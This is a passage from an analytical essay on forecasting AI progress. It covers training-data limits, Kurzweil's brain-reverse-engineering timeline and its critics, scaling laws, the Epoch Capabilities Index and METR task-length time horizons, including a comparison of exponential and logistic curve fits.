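Most of the substitutes only postpone the shortage. Even if the best gains from better training methods and from rewriting could be multiplied together, the resulting 27-fold gain would cover less than four years of growth at 2.4-fold a year. The two gains probably overlap, since both methods extract more from the same text. Developers could also keep the data fixed and build larger models. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this could match the gains from about a hundredfold increase in training compute before progress levelled off. At fivefold growth a year, compute would increase that much in less than three years.

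With practice tasks, a model can keep generating new attempts and learning from the results, so human text doesn't limit what it can discover. OpenAI's results on the Fourier transform and matrix multiplication, for example, went beyond anything people had published. Models also kept improving after April 2025, when the largest disclosed data sets stopped growing.

A shortage of human text probably won't stop progress in mathematics and programming, because computers can easily check many answers in these fields. A model can attempt a million programming tasks in a day. The shortage could matter much more in fields where the answer has to come from people or experiments. For example, finding out whether a new drug works still takes a clinical trial.

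## Knowledge of the brain

The last of Kurzweil's building blocks is knowledge of the human brain, which in 2005 was his main reason for expecting the software of intelligence to arrive on time.

### Why Kurzweil looked to the brain

Kurzweil thought engineers had mostly built AI without copying the brain because they lacked the tools to see how it worked. He predicted that with better scanners, researchers would find the basic wiring pattern of a brain region, learn how each type of neuron in it behaves, and write a program that does the region's job. He expected that by the 2020s, billions of robots the size of blood cells would scan the brain from inside its capillaries.

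He considered the task manageable because a system can be simpler to describe as a whole than in its parts. A single insulin-producing cell in the pancreas is very complicated, but modelling how millions of them regulate insulin is much easier. Similarly, he estimated that reproducing what the brain's regions do would take about a thousandth of the computing needed to simulate the details inside its neurons. One of his examples was a program by the researcher Lloyd Watts that located and identified sounds much as human hearing does.

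His timetable depended on his claim that the resolution of non-invasive scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year.

### Scanner resolution

Kurzweil measured resolution by volume, so one doubling halves the volume of the smallest block of tissue a scanner can distinguish but shrinks its width by only about a fifth. The most common method, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), detects changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. In 2005 Kurzweil gave its resolution as one to three millimetres. Yearly doubling would have shrunk a block one millimetre wide to 0.016 millimetres by 2023, about the width of a neuron's cell body.

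The resolution of whole-brain scans improved much more slowly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a custom-built scanner from 2023 that images the whole brain in blocks 0.56 millimetres wide. Compared with one-millimetre blocks in 2005, this is a 5.7-fold improvement by volume, or a doubling every seven years. Starting from three-millimetre blocks gives a doubling time of 2.5 years, but that compares an ordinary scan from 2005 with one of the best from 2023. Typical studies still use blocks a few millimetres wide.

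Better scanners also can't make fMRI much faster. The change in blood oxygen takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, so a single image can reflect more than 20 spoken words.

The claim about databases is harder to check because researchers publish little of their data. Experts told Zanichelli and colleagues that less than 5 percent is public.

### Neurons recorded at once

Recording single neurons requires electrodes in the brain or a microscope aimed at exposed tissue. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording examined 56 studies from five decades and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled every 7.4 years. They predicted that researchers would be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years. *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) finds that this forecast has largely held, since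 researchers now routinely record hundreds to thousands of neurons.

Later estimates show faster improvement. The 2021 figures in the table come from xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a blog post that fitted several curves to an enlarged data set, and from Stevenson's response to it. The last row is calculated from a roughly hundredfold gain that Zanichelli and colleagues report.

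| What is counted | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, 2011 estimate | 7.4 years |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, 2021 estimates | 4.5–5.6 years |
| The same, if growth is speeding up | 3.6 years in 2021 |
| Neurons recorded with microscopes, 2021 estimate | just under 2 years |
| Neurons multiplied by measurements per second, 2008–2025 | 2.6 years |

This partly supports Kurzweil's bolder claim that growth rates themselves rise. However, the post's finding that a double exponential fits the electrode data better than a plain one is a judgement by eye, with no score that penalises the extra parameter. All the doubling times are longer than one year.

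The microscope figures also overstate progress. Researchers can now film about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, the brain's outer layer, but only six to ten times a second, which is too slow to catch individual signals. Electrodes record several thousand neurons with millisecond precision. Zanichelli and colleagues count at most 200 measurements per second for each neuron. By that count, a million neurons filmed six times a second provide only six times as much data as 5,000 neurons recorded with electrodes.

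Recording from human brains is much further behind. The microscope methods reach only about a millimetre into the tissue and usually require genetically altered neurons, so researchers can't use them in people. A single probe has recorded up to about 100 neurons at once during human brain surgery. Recording all 86 billion would take 30 more doublings, or more than a century even if each took only 3.6 years, and the damage from so many electrodes would rule this out long before then. No one has recorded 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, even in a worm that has only 300.

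### Wiring maps

A wiring map, or connectome, shows every neuron in a piece of tissue and the connections between them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. A nerve fibre one millimetre long can run through 50,000 images, and an error in any of them can interrupt the tracing.

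| Tissue | Year | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), whole nervous system | 1986 | 300 | Complete, pieced together from several worms |
| Fruit fly, whole adult brain | 2024 | 140,000 | Complete |
| Human cortex, 1 mm³ | 2024 | 16,000 cells | People had checked 104 cells at release |
| Mouse cortex, 1 mm³ | 2025 | 120,000 | People have checked about 2 percent |

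Between the worm map and the fly map, the size of the largest complete map doubled every 4.3 years on average. But an exponential curve fits any two points, and this growth wasn't steady. Mapping the worm took 15 years, largely by hand with coloured pens, and a fly's brain wasn't completely mapped until the 2020s, when faster microscopes and AI tracing made it practical.

The inflation-adjusted cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, halving about every five years. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The real figure would be higher with today's methods, because mammalian neurons are larger and more intricate. Checking just the nearby branches of one difficult mouse neuron takes about 40 hours and costs around $400.

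In 2025 researchers introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system that made checking 84 times as fast on high-quality images. If it works as well on other tissue, it will cut the cost of checking as much as 34 years of progress at the old rate would have.

The amount of raw data has grown enormously. Kurzweil expected engineers to draw on thousands of trillions of bytes from brain scans and models. A single cubic millimetre of human cortex, about a millionth of a brain, produced 1,400 trillion bytes.

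### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn’t Near* (October 2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's timetable, arguing that meeting it would take a massive acceleration in scientists' understanding of every part of the brain. They expected progress in understanding to slow instead, because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they explain that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need. Evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. In another passage, in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they add that the more closely researchers look at neurons, the more variation they find. If Allen and Greaves are right, data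 on the brain could grow exponentially while understanding grew slowly.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that his critics had ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. The book's main answer is that the brain's structure is repetitive. The cerebellum contains more than half of the brain's neurons, but the genome describes its basic wiring only once, and the brain repeats that pattern billions of times. By his estimate of its compressed size, the genome is too small to hold a separate design for every structure.

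The biologist PZ Myers had already attacked this argument in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). He objected that a growing embryo adds information at every stage, so the size of the genome doesn't limit the complexity of the result. Similarly, counting the transistors in a processor doesn't show how complicated its software is.

Kurzweil's point counts against the idea that evolution designed each structure individually, but a short design can still be very hard to decipher. To get from the genome to a brain, researchers would have to work out how proteins fold and how cells move, connect and respond to experience. The number of bytes in the genome doesn't indicate how long that would take.

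In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) avoids the dispute by arguing that people could scan a brain and simulate it without understanding it. However, they would still need to know which details to copy.

### What would settle the dispute

AI Impacts concludes that resolving the disagreement would require better measures of progress in neuroscience and a clearer idea of how that progress affects AI. The field still lacks such measures. Zanichelli and colleagues found no standard way to evaluate models of brains. They also couldn't establish a reliable trend for neuron-tracing software, because studies differ in image quality, computing power and the kind of neuron traced. The disagreement is about how well researchers understand the brain, which counts of recorded or mapped neurons don't measure.

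A more useful measure would be how accurately a model predicts brain activity and behaviour that its makers have not seen, including the effects of switching particular neurons on or off. On Kurzweil's view, accuracy should improve soon after the data do. If the complexity brake is real, each further gain in accuracy should take more data and more researchers than the last.

One result from Stevenson and Kording's 2011 paper suggests that knowledge of the brain improves more slowly than the ability to record from it. They predicted when a neuron would fire from the activity of the other neurons recorded with it, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Exponential growth in the number of neurons recorded would therefore bring only linear gains in accuracy, and Stevenson and Kording expected even those gains to level off once a recording included most of a neuron's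 inputs.

Research on the worm supports the same conclusion. The worm's wiring map has existed since 1986, yet the best simulations reproduce only a few behaviours, such as crawling in a zigzag. In 2023 researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often didn't follow the map, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they aren't directly connected to. The complete map therefore lacked an essential part of the system, as Allen and Greaves would have expected.

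The fruit fly fits Kurzweil's view better. By 2025, only a year after the map of its whole brain, models based on fly wiring had correctly predicted how some neurons respond and which circuits control feeding and grooming, even though the models largely left out the slower chemical signals that adjust how neurons behave. Researchers could repeat this comparison as maps of larger brains appear. The brake is weak if useful models keep following within a year or two, and strong if the delay grows with the size of the brain or if models keep failing until researchers add another layer of detail.

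Kurzweil's forecast of effective models of the human brain by the mid-2020s has failed. Computing power is no longer the main obstacle, since researchers have run a simulation with 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has. But nobody has mapped the connections of a human brain, so most of the connections in such a simulation are estimates.

### Software from another source

AI became far more capable anyway. The neural networks behind it draw partly on early neuroscience, as they descend from a simplified model of the neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. Developers train them with backpropagation, which traces an error back through the network to calculate how to adjust each connection. Kurzweil acknowledged in 2005 that this worked well in computers, but he thought real brains could not learn that way because they appeared to lack the necessary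 backward connections.

AI has since contributed more to brain research than it has drawn from it. AI software made the large brain maps affordable, whereas Kurzweil expected brain maps to provide the software for AI.

According to *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, AI Impacts' summary of Allen and Greaves's argument, the software can come from understanding the brain, duplicating it or building something equivalent from scratch. The complexity brake most directly slows the first approach. Developers made rapid progress by building from scratch, without needing a theory of how the brain works. Allen and Greaves may therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about AI even if they were right about neuroscience.

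Kurzweil argued that a compact design can produce something enormously complex by learning from experience, and this idea has held up better than his choice of route to artificial intelligence. For example, a program of a few thousand lines can train a language model with billions of parameters.

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes his forecast as an AI that could pass for human by 2029, built by researchers who had reverse-engineered the brain. Later progress in AI makes passing for human by that date look far more plausible than it did to his critics, but researchers have not reverse-engineered the brain. The growth rates he cited had little to do with this progress. If brain scanning had stopped improving in 2005, today's language models would probably be much the same.

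The law of accelerating returns predicts that one method will replace another, and a defender could reply that this is what happened. Kurzweil allowed in 2005 that the algorithms might come from outside brain research, but he gave no growth rate for any alternative. If any successful input can replace one that fell behind, the law can't be tested on the inputs. The arrival of capable AI makes his conclusion more likely to be true, but it doesn't support his argument for it, and trends in brain research can't be used to predict when the next advances will come.

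## From inputs to benchmark scores

Computing power, the best-measured input to AI, has grown roughly exponentially for long stretches. AI's abilities need not improve at the same rate, and how much they improve with each increase in computing power depends partly on how researchers measure them.

### Scaling laws

Developers can estimate how good a large model will be before they train it. They train a series of smaller models, record how badly each one predicts the next token of text, and fit a formula called a scaling law. With training compute as the only input, a simple version is

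L = E + a·C^(−α),

where L is the model's error and C is its training compute. E is the irreducible error, which remains however much computing the developer uses, because nobody can predict every next word. The rest, a·C^(−α), is the reducible error. The constant a sets its size, and the exponent α sets how quickly it falls. Fuller versions have separate terms for the size of the model and the amount of data.

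To halve the reducible error, a developer has to multiply training compute by 2^(1/α). If α is 0.05, the factor is 2²⁰, or about a million.

| Exponent α | Extra computing needed to halve the reducible error | Time needed if compute doubles every 5.2 months | Time needed if compute grows 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10-fold | 1.4 years | 6 years |
| 0.1 | 1,000-fold | 4.3 years | 17 years |
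| 0.05 | 1,000,000-fold | 8.7 years | 35 years |

Exponential growth in computing therefore makes the reducible error shrink exponentially, but slowly. The error's halving time is the doubling time of computing divided by α.

Weather forecasting has a similarly small exponent. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found that the error in three-day temperature forecasts for the United States was proportional to the forecasters' computing power raised to the exponent −0.0355. At that rate, halving the error takes about 300 million times as much computing. Between 1972 and 2017 the average error nearly halved, from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit, while the forecasters' computing power grew about 51 percent a year, or more than 100 million-fold in total.

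A fall in error doesn't translate directly into ability, though. Suppose a task has ten steps and any mistake ruins it. If the error rate per step halves from 20 to 10 percent, the chance of finishing the task rises from 11 to 35 percent. If it halves again, to 5 percent, the chance rises to 60 percent. How often a system must succeed to be useful also depends on the task. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an online essay from 2026, contrasts an autopilot, which is useless unless it is almost always right, with a system that makes scientific breakthroughs, which would be valuable even if it rarely succeeded.

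### What computing power bought in five fields

Thompson and colleagues collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. They found that in each, a tenfold increase in computing power went with a roughly constant gain in performance, so exponential growth in computing power went with linear progress. The gains for chess and Go are measured in Elo points, the units of the rating system that chess players use.

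| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Share of variation that computing accounts for | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Drilling success higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

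The evidence is much better for some fields than for others. The researchers read about 200 papers on protein folding and could work out the computing power for only five systems. They had planned to study four oil companies but dropped three because the data were too sparse or looked unreliable. BP's result also leaves out a strong opposing trend. With the same computing power, its success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year, because the easier sites were already gone.

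The split between computing and other causes is uncertain too. Programs and computers improved in the same years, so a correlation with computing power partly reflects progress in software. In chess, causes other than computing power seem to account for only 12 percent of the variation. Yet Thompson and colleagues cite a test which suggested that a modern chess program could have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov on an ordinary computer from 1994, whereas IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him a few years later. Computing power clearly does help, which forecasters can test by running the same weather model for longer. But the gains in the table probably overstate what computing would have achieved without better software.

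The data also can't establish that progress was exactly linear. Thompson and colleagues fitted power laws too, which matched the records about equally well (for the weather, an R² of 0.92, compared with 0.94 for the linear fit). When the exponent is so small, the two curves nearly coincide over the observed range, but they differ further out. If each tenfold increase in computing kept removing a third of a degree of error, nine more such increases would make three-day forecasts perfect, which is impossible. Under the power law, the error would keep shrinking without ever reaching zero.

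### Thorstad's argument

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses these results to dispute the hypothesis that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses people. He argues that by almost any measure, exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear growth in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, continuing present hardware trends will not make it grow exponentially.

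Thorstad's other evidence is the number of transistors on the best chips, which rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years. He expects many readers to find this implausible. He adds that anyone who accepts it should explain what kind of intelligence has grown so much, and why more of it would bring the powers that a singularity requires.

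He concludes that if intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing, then exponential growth in intelligence requires computing to grow faster than exponentially. That is true if intelligence rises with the logarithm of computing. For intelligence to double from one unit to two, then four, then eight, computing would have to rise 10-fold, then 100-fold, then 10,000-fold. Kurzweil's double exponential would grow this way, but the price of computation has not followed it in recent decades.

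However, the conclusion doesn't hold for some relations that are less than proportional. If intelligence rose with the 0.3 power of the transistor count, it would have grown about 180-fold in those 50 years. That growth would still be exponential, at 0.3 times the transistor count's rate on a logarithmic scale. The transistor example is therefore evidence against strict proportionality, but it doesn't show whether the relation is a power law or logarithmic.

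The five measures of performance can't settle this either, because none of them could have grown exponentially for long. The protein score and the drilling success rate can't exceed 100, and forecast error can't fall below zero. Elo ratings have no ceiling, but they are logarithmic by design.

### Ratings and odds

If two players have ratings S_A and S_B, the Elo system gives the chance that A wins, ignoring draws, as

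P = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)).

The odds that A wins, P/(1 − P), are therefore 10^((S_A − S_B)/400), and every 120 points of difference doubles them. Chess programs gained 242 points from ten times the computing, which multiplies their odds of beating a given opponent by four. On average they gained 37.6 points a year, so their odds doubled every 3.2 years. Go programs gained 84 points a year, so their odds doubled about every 17 months. Progress in both games was linear when measured in ratings and exponential when measured in odds.

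Walsh (2016) pointed out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it, though he too doubts that a singularity will happen.

For games, the odds of winning are a good answer to Thorstad. They have a true zero, for a player who always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating each opponent. Being good at chess is also almost the same as winning at chess. The answer should work for other contests where all that matters is who wins, such as bidding for a contract.

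For most other work, converting a result into odds only restates it. A model that answers half the questions on a mathematics test has odds of 1 to 1, and a model that answers a third has odds of 1 to 2. The first has twice the odds, but that doesn't make it twice as good at mathematics. The 2026 essay gives the example of two workers, Alice and Bob, with Alice 10 percent more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1 percent will nearly always hire Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50 percent will choose almost at random. Alice's odds of getting the job are much higher with the first employer, though her ability is the same.

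Even in chess, the odds of winning can mislead as a measure of skill. The best programs now never lose to people, largely because people make clear mistakes and the programs don't. This makes the programs' odds practically infinite, though few players would call them infinitely better.

Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure that does grow exponentially. They can, but whichever measure they choose, they would still have to explain why it matters. For instance, they would have to explain why doubling a model's odds of success on a test should double its contribution to AI research.

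But changing the scale used to measure progress doesn't change when AI reaches a milestone, and linear progress can pass important ones. Computer chess ratings rose roughly in a straight line from novice level in 1957, and by 2021 the best program was rated 665 points above the highest rating any person had ever reached. To predict when AI will be able to do a researcher's job, a forecaster needs to know how much more computing that takes, which can't be determined just from whether progress is linear or exponential.

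### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Following AI's progress over several years is difficult because most benchmarks are useful for only one to three years, after models stop scoring near zero and before every good model scores near 100 percent. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* explains how the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale. The useful periods of different benchmarks overlap, so the scores of models that took two benchmarks show how much harder one is than the other. In March 2023, GPT-4 solved 92 percent of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but only 1 percent of a mock version of the AIME, a difficult American school math competition. In August 2025, GPT-5 solved 87 percent of the mock AIME and 25 percent of FrontierMath, which is harder still.

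The index uses the formula

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. This α has nothing to do with the exponent in a scaling law. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a logistic curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. With a slope of 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88 percent, and a model one unit below it scores 27 percent. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match all the known scores. By June 2026 the index covered 41 benchmarks.

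The formula fits equally well if every ability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if all of them double while the slopes halve. Epoch AI therefore had to choose a scale, and it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An earlier version gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7. A rise from 100 to 110 doesn't mean that a model has become 10 percent more capable, and Epoch AI calls absolute scores meaningless by themselves.

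Differences between scores are harder to interpret. Epoch AI says that a gain of ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. As with Elo, a steady rise in the index means an exponential rise in the odds of a correct answer, but the rate depends on the benchmark's slope. The index rose 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and the odds of solving a problem rose about 90-fold on the mock AIME and about 30-fold on FrontierMath.

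*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes that equal gains are equally impressive. The distances between models depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve of the same basic shape. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that a straight line cut off at both ends fits the scores just as well and gives much the same overall picture. But if each benchmark's curve could take any rising shape, the scores would reveal only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

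People's impressions don't match the distances well either. *A Rosetta Stone* estimates that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found it less impressive. The paper suggests that people were used to the many models released in between, or that sparse data on early models distorted the estimate.

Combining more benchmarks may not solve the problem. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, another online essay, warns that benchmarks are not independent, so 20 of them with the same trend might provide only three separate pieces of evidence. It adds that a jump of 20 percentage points on FrontierMath, which has 300 problems, could mean a broad advance in mathematics or a single new skill that solves 60 similar problems. Using one number also assumes that models differ mainly in general ability. That is a reasonable approximation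 for comparing language models with each other, but it works poorly for comparing them with people, who find some benchmarks trivial and others nearly impossible. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore tries measuring four separate skills instead of one.

### The steeper slope since 2024

The index is calculated without using dates or computing power, yet the best scores have risen over time in nearly straight lines. The rise sped up in 2024, the year of the first reasoning models, and Epoch AI estimates that it has been 14 points a year since then.

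In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Growth of 14 points a year from GPT-5's score in August 2025 would have reached about 168 by then, so the new model was roughly five months ahead. One model is not enough evidence of a new trend, and the causes of faster growth at individual companies are disputed.

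If each tenfold increase in training compute added a fixed number of points, benchmark scores should have started rising faster only when training compute began to grow faster. But training compute for most leading models was growing slowly when the scores sped up. Developers got more ability from a similar amount of training compute by training models to reason and letting them compute for longer before answering. The ability gained from a given amount of compute can therefore change within months, which makes any long extrapolation from past scores unreliable.

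Part of the change may come from the benchmarks, though. The 2026 essay on y-axes found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Many of them test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, so adding them could tilt the whole scale towards the strengths of reasoning models. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a gentler slope, showed no acceleration, which fits this explanation. But Epoch AI did find an acceleration in a group of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete. The essay suggests that the same distortion affects those measures, but describes its case as far from conclusive, because newer benchmarks might separate models more sharply and the formula might account for this correctly. The size of the change in slope is therefore less certain than that models kept improving.

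The index can't show whether AI's abilities as a whole grow linearly or exponentially. When Epoch AI launched it, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so the same progress looks linear when measured by the index and exponential when measured by the time horizon.

### From effective compute to ability

In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues leave open how ability depends on computing. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, the product of 1.5-fold growth in computing per dollar, 2.5-fold growth in investment and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. They expect slow progress if linear gains in ability require exponentially more effective compute, but exponential progress if ability grows in proportion to effective compute. They consider both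 possible, along with anything in between, and even faster growth if AI speeds up its own development.

Some of the evidence points to slow progress. Just giving a search program more computing power fails on almost every realistic problem, because the number of possibilities grows too quickly. Even chess programs depend on methods that rule out most moves early. Theorists have also described algorithms that are certain to become more intelligent with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need resources that grow very rapidly to produce linear gains.

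Genewein and colleagues point out that scores on many benchmarks have recently risen faster than linearly with time. This is weak evidence that ability is accelerating, because a benchmark score that follows a logistic curve speeds up on its way from zero to 50 percent even when the underlying ability rises at a steady rate. They also cite mixed evidence from scaling laws, which have predicted improvements well over a limited range, though some simple ones have failed outside it.

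A stronger argument for exponential growth is that developers can use ten times the computing to run ten times as many copies of a model, even if no copy is more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues calculate that tenfold annual growth in computing for a decade would allow ten billion copies for each one that can run today. Using a more cautious estimate, in which the cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls fourfold a year, they find that work costing $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. This drop depends heavily on continued progress in algorithms. If only hardware improved, by 1.5-fold a year, the same work would cost about $17 million.

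How much the copies achieve depends on the work. If a company has ten times as many routine letters to answer, ten times as many copies can answer them. With a difficult proof, more copies can raise the chance of finding it. If each independent attempt has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, 1,000 attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing the proof, and a program such as Lean can pick out the correct one. Running more copies of the same model in the same way won't help if the model has no chance of finding the proof.

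## The length of tasks that AI can complete

Percentage scores have a ceiling, so testing for exponential growth requires a measure with no upper limit. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Forecasters rely heavily on this measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

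### How METR measures a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. The original study, by Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), used 170 tasks, 66 of them new and short.

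METR then runs each model on every task several times and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever β is, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. For example, with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86, a model completes 80 percent of 12-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of five-hour tasks.

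The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many copies of a model could divide them up. The 50 percent success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

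Finally, METR calculates the doubling time from a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the record-holders' horizons over their release dates.

### A doubling time that keeps changing

In March 2025, METR reported that the length of tasks that AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. But newer models improved faster. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

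In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-measured 14 models. The table gives the doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, with intervals where METR provides them:

| Models released | Old tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 2019 row hardly changed because METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) used a further set of harder tasks and reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

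These shrinking doubling times contradict a single exponential, because the horizon grew faster after 2023 than before. How much faster depends on the tasks. On the old tasks, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 overlaps widely with the interval for the whole period. On the revised tasks, the interval since 2023 ends just below the start of the old tasks' interval for the whole period.

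The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. Lowering the early estimates makes the trend steeper. Between the first GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon doubled every 172 days on the old tasks and every 151 days on the revised ones. Changing only GPT-4's estimate accounts for about four fifths of that difference. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers them an improvement overall.

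The change of pace around 2024 coincides with the first reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from early 2026, argues that companies got a temporary boost by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. It predicts that doublings will again take seven months in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a large part of the companies' computing. The pace had not slowed to that rate by November 2026. But hyperbolic growth would require the doubling time to keep shrinking, and 110 days is no shorter than the 89 days METR found for models since 2024. Two exponentials joined at a break describe the history at least as well as hyperbolic growth does.

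Forecasts have missed in both directions. Greenblatt had thought eight-hour horizons plausible by August 2025, when GPT-5 reached a little over two hours on the old tasks. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too low. In November Kinniment and colleagues estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models, close to her original median.

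That figure is also lower than the new doubling time implies. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the revised tasks in late 2025, and a year of growth at METR's latest rate would have raised the record to about 54 hours. The harder tasks may give lower readings, or growth may have slowed during 2026, but we can't tell which by comparing results from different task sets.

### The case for an S-curve

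In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data are also compatible with growth that levels off soon. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 record-holding models on the old tasks, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025. METR had rejected the logistic curve because it found no sign of a slowdown and because tiny differences in early data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

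The two teams measured errors differently. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same whether the horizon is two minutes or two hours. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, apparently in minutes, so their curve can miss the early models' short horizons by huge factors while adding almost nothing to the total error.

A logistic curve with their midpoint, refitted to METR's figures for the five record-holders of 2025, puts the first GPT-4 at about ten seconds. METR measured 5.4 minutes, so the curve is off by a factor of about 30. It puts OpenAI's o3 at 83 minutes, close to the measured 94. Yet when the errors are squared in minutes, o3's counts nearly five times as much as GPT-4's. Measuring errors in minutes therefore favours whichever curve best follows the last few models, whose task lengths rose roughly in a straight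 line during 2025, while measuring them in logarithms favours a curve that grows by the same percentage throughout.

Scoring in logarithms suits this question better than scoring in minutes, because exponential growth means growth by a constant percentage and the uncertainty in METR's estimates is roughly proportional to their size. For example, the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 173 minutes, with an interval of 81 to 411. Scoring in minutes gives the most weight to such uncertain estimates.

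Ge and colleagues also tested a model with two parts. They assume that ability is a product,

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r),

where b is the quality of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For models without reasoning training, r is zero. They tried logistic, exponential and more flexible curves for b and r:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
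| Single logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two parts, both flexible | 512 | 23 minutes |
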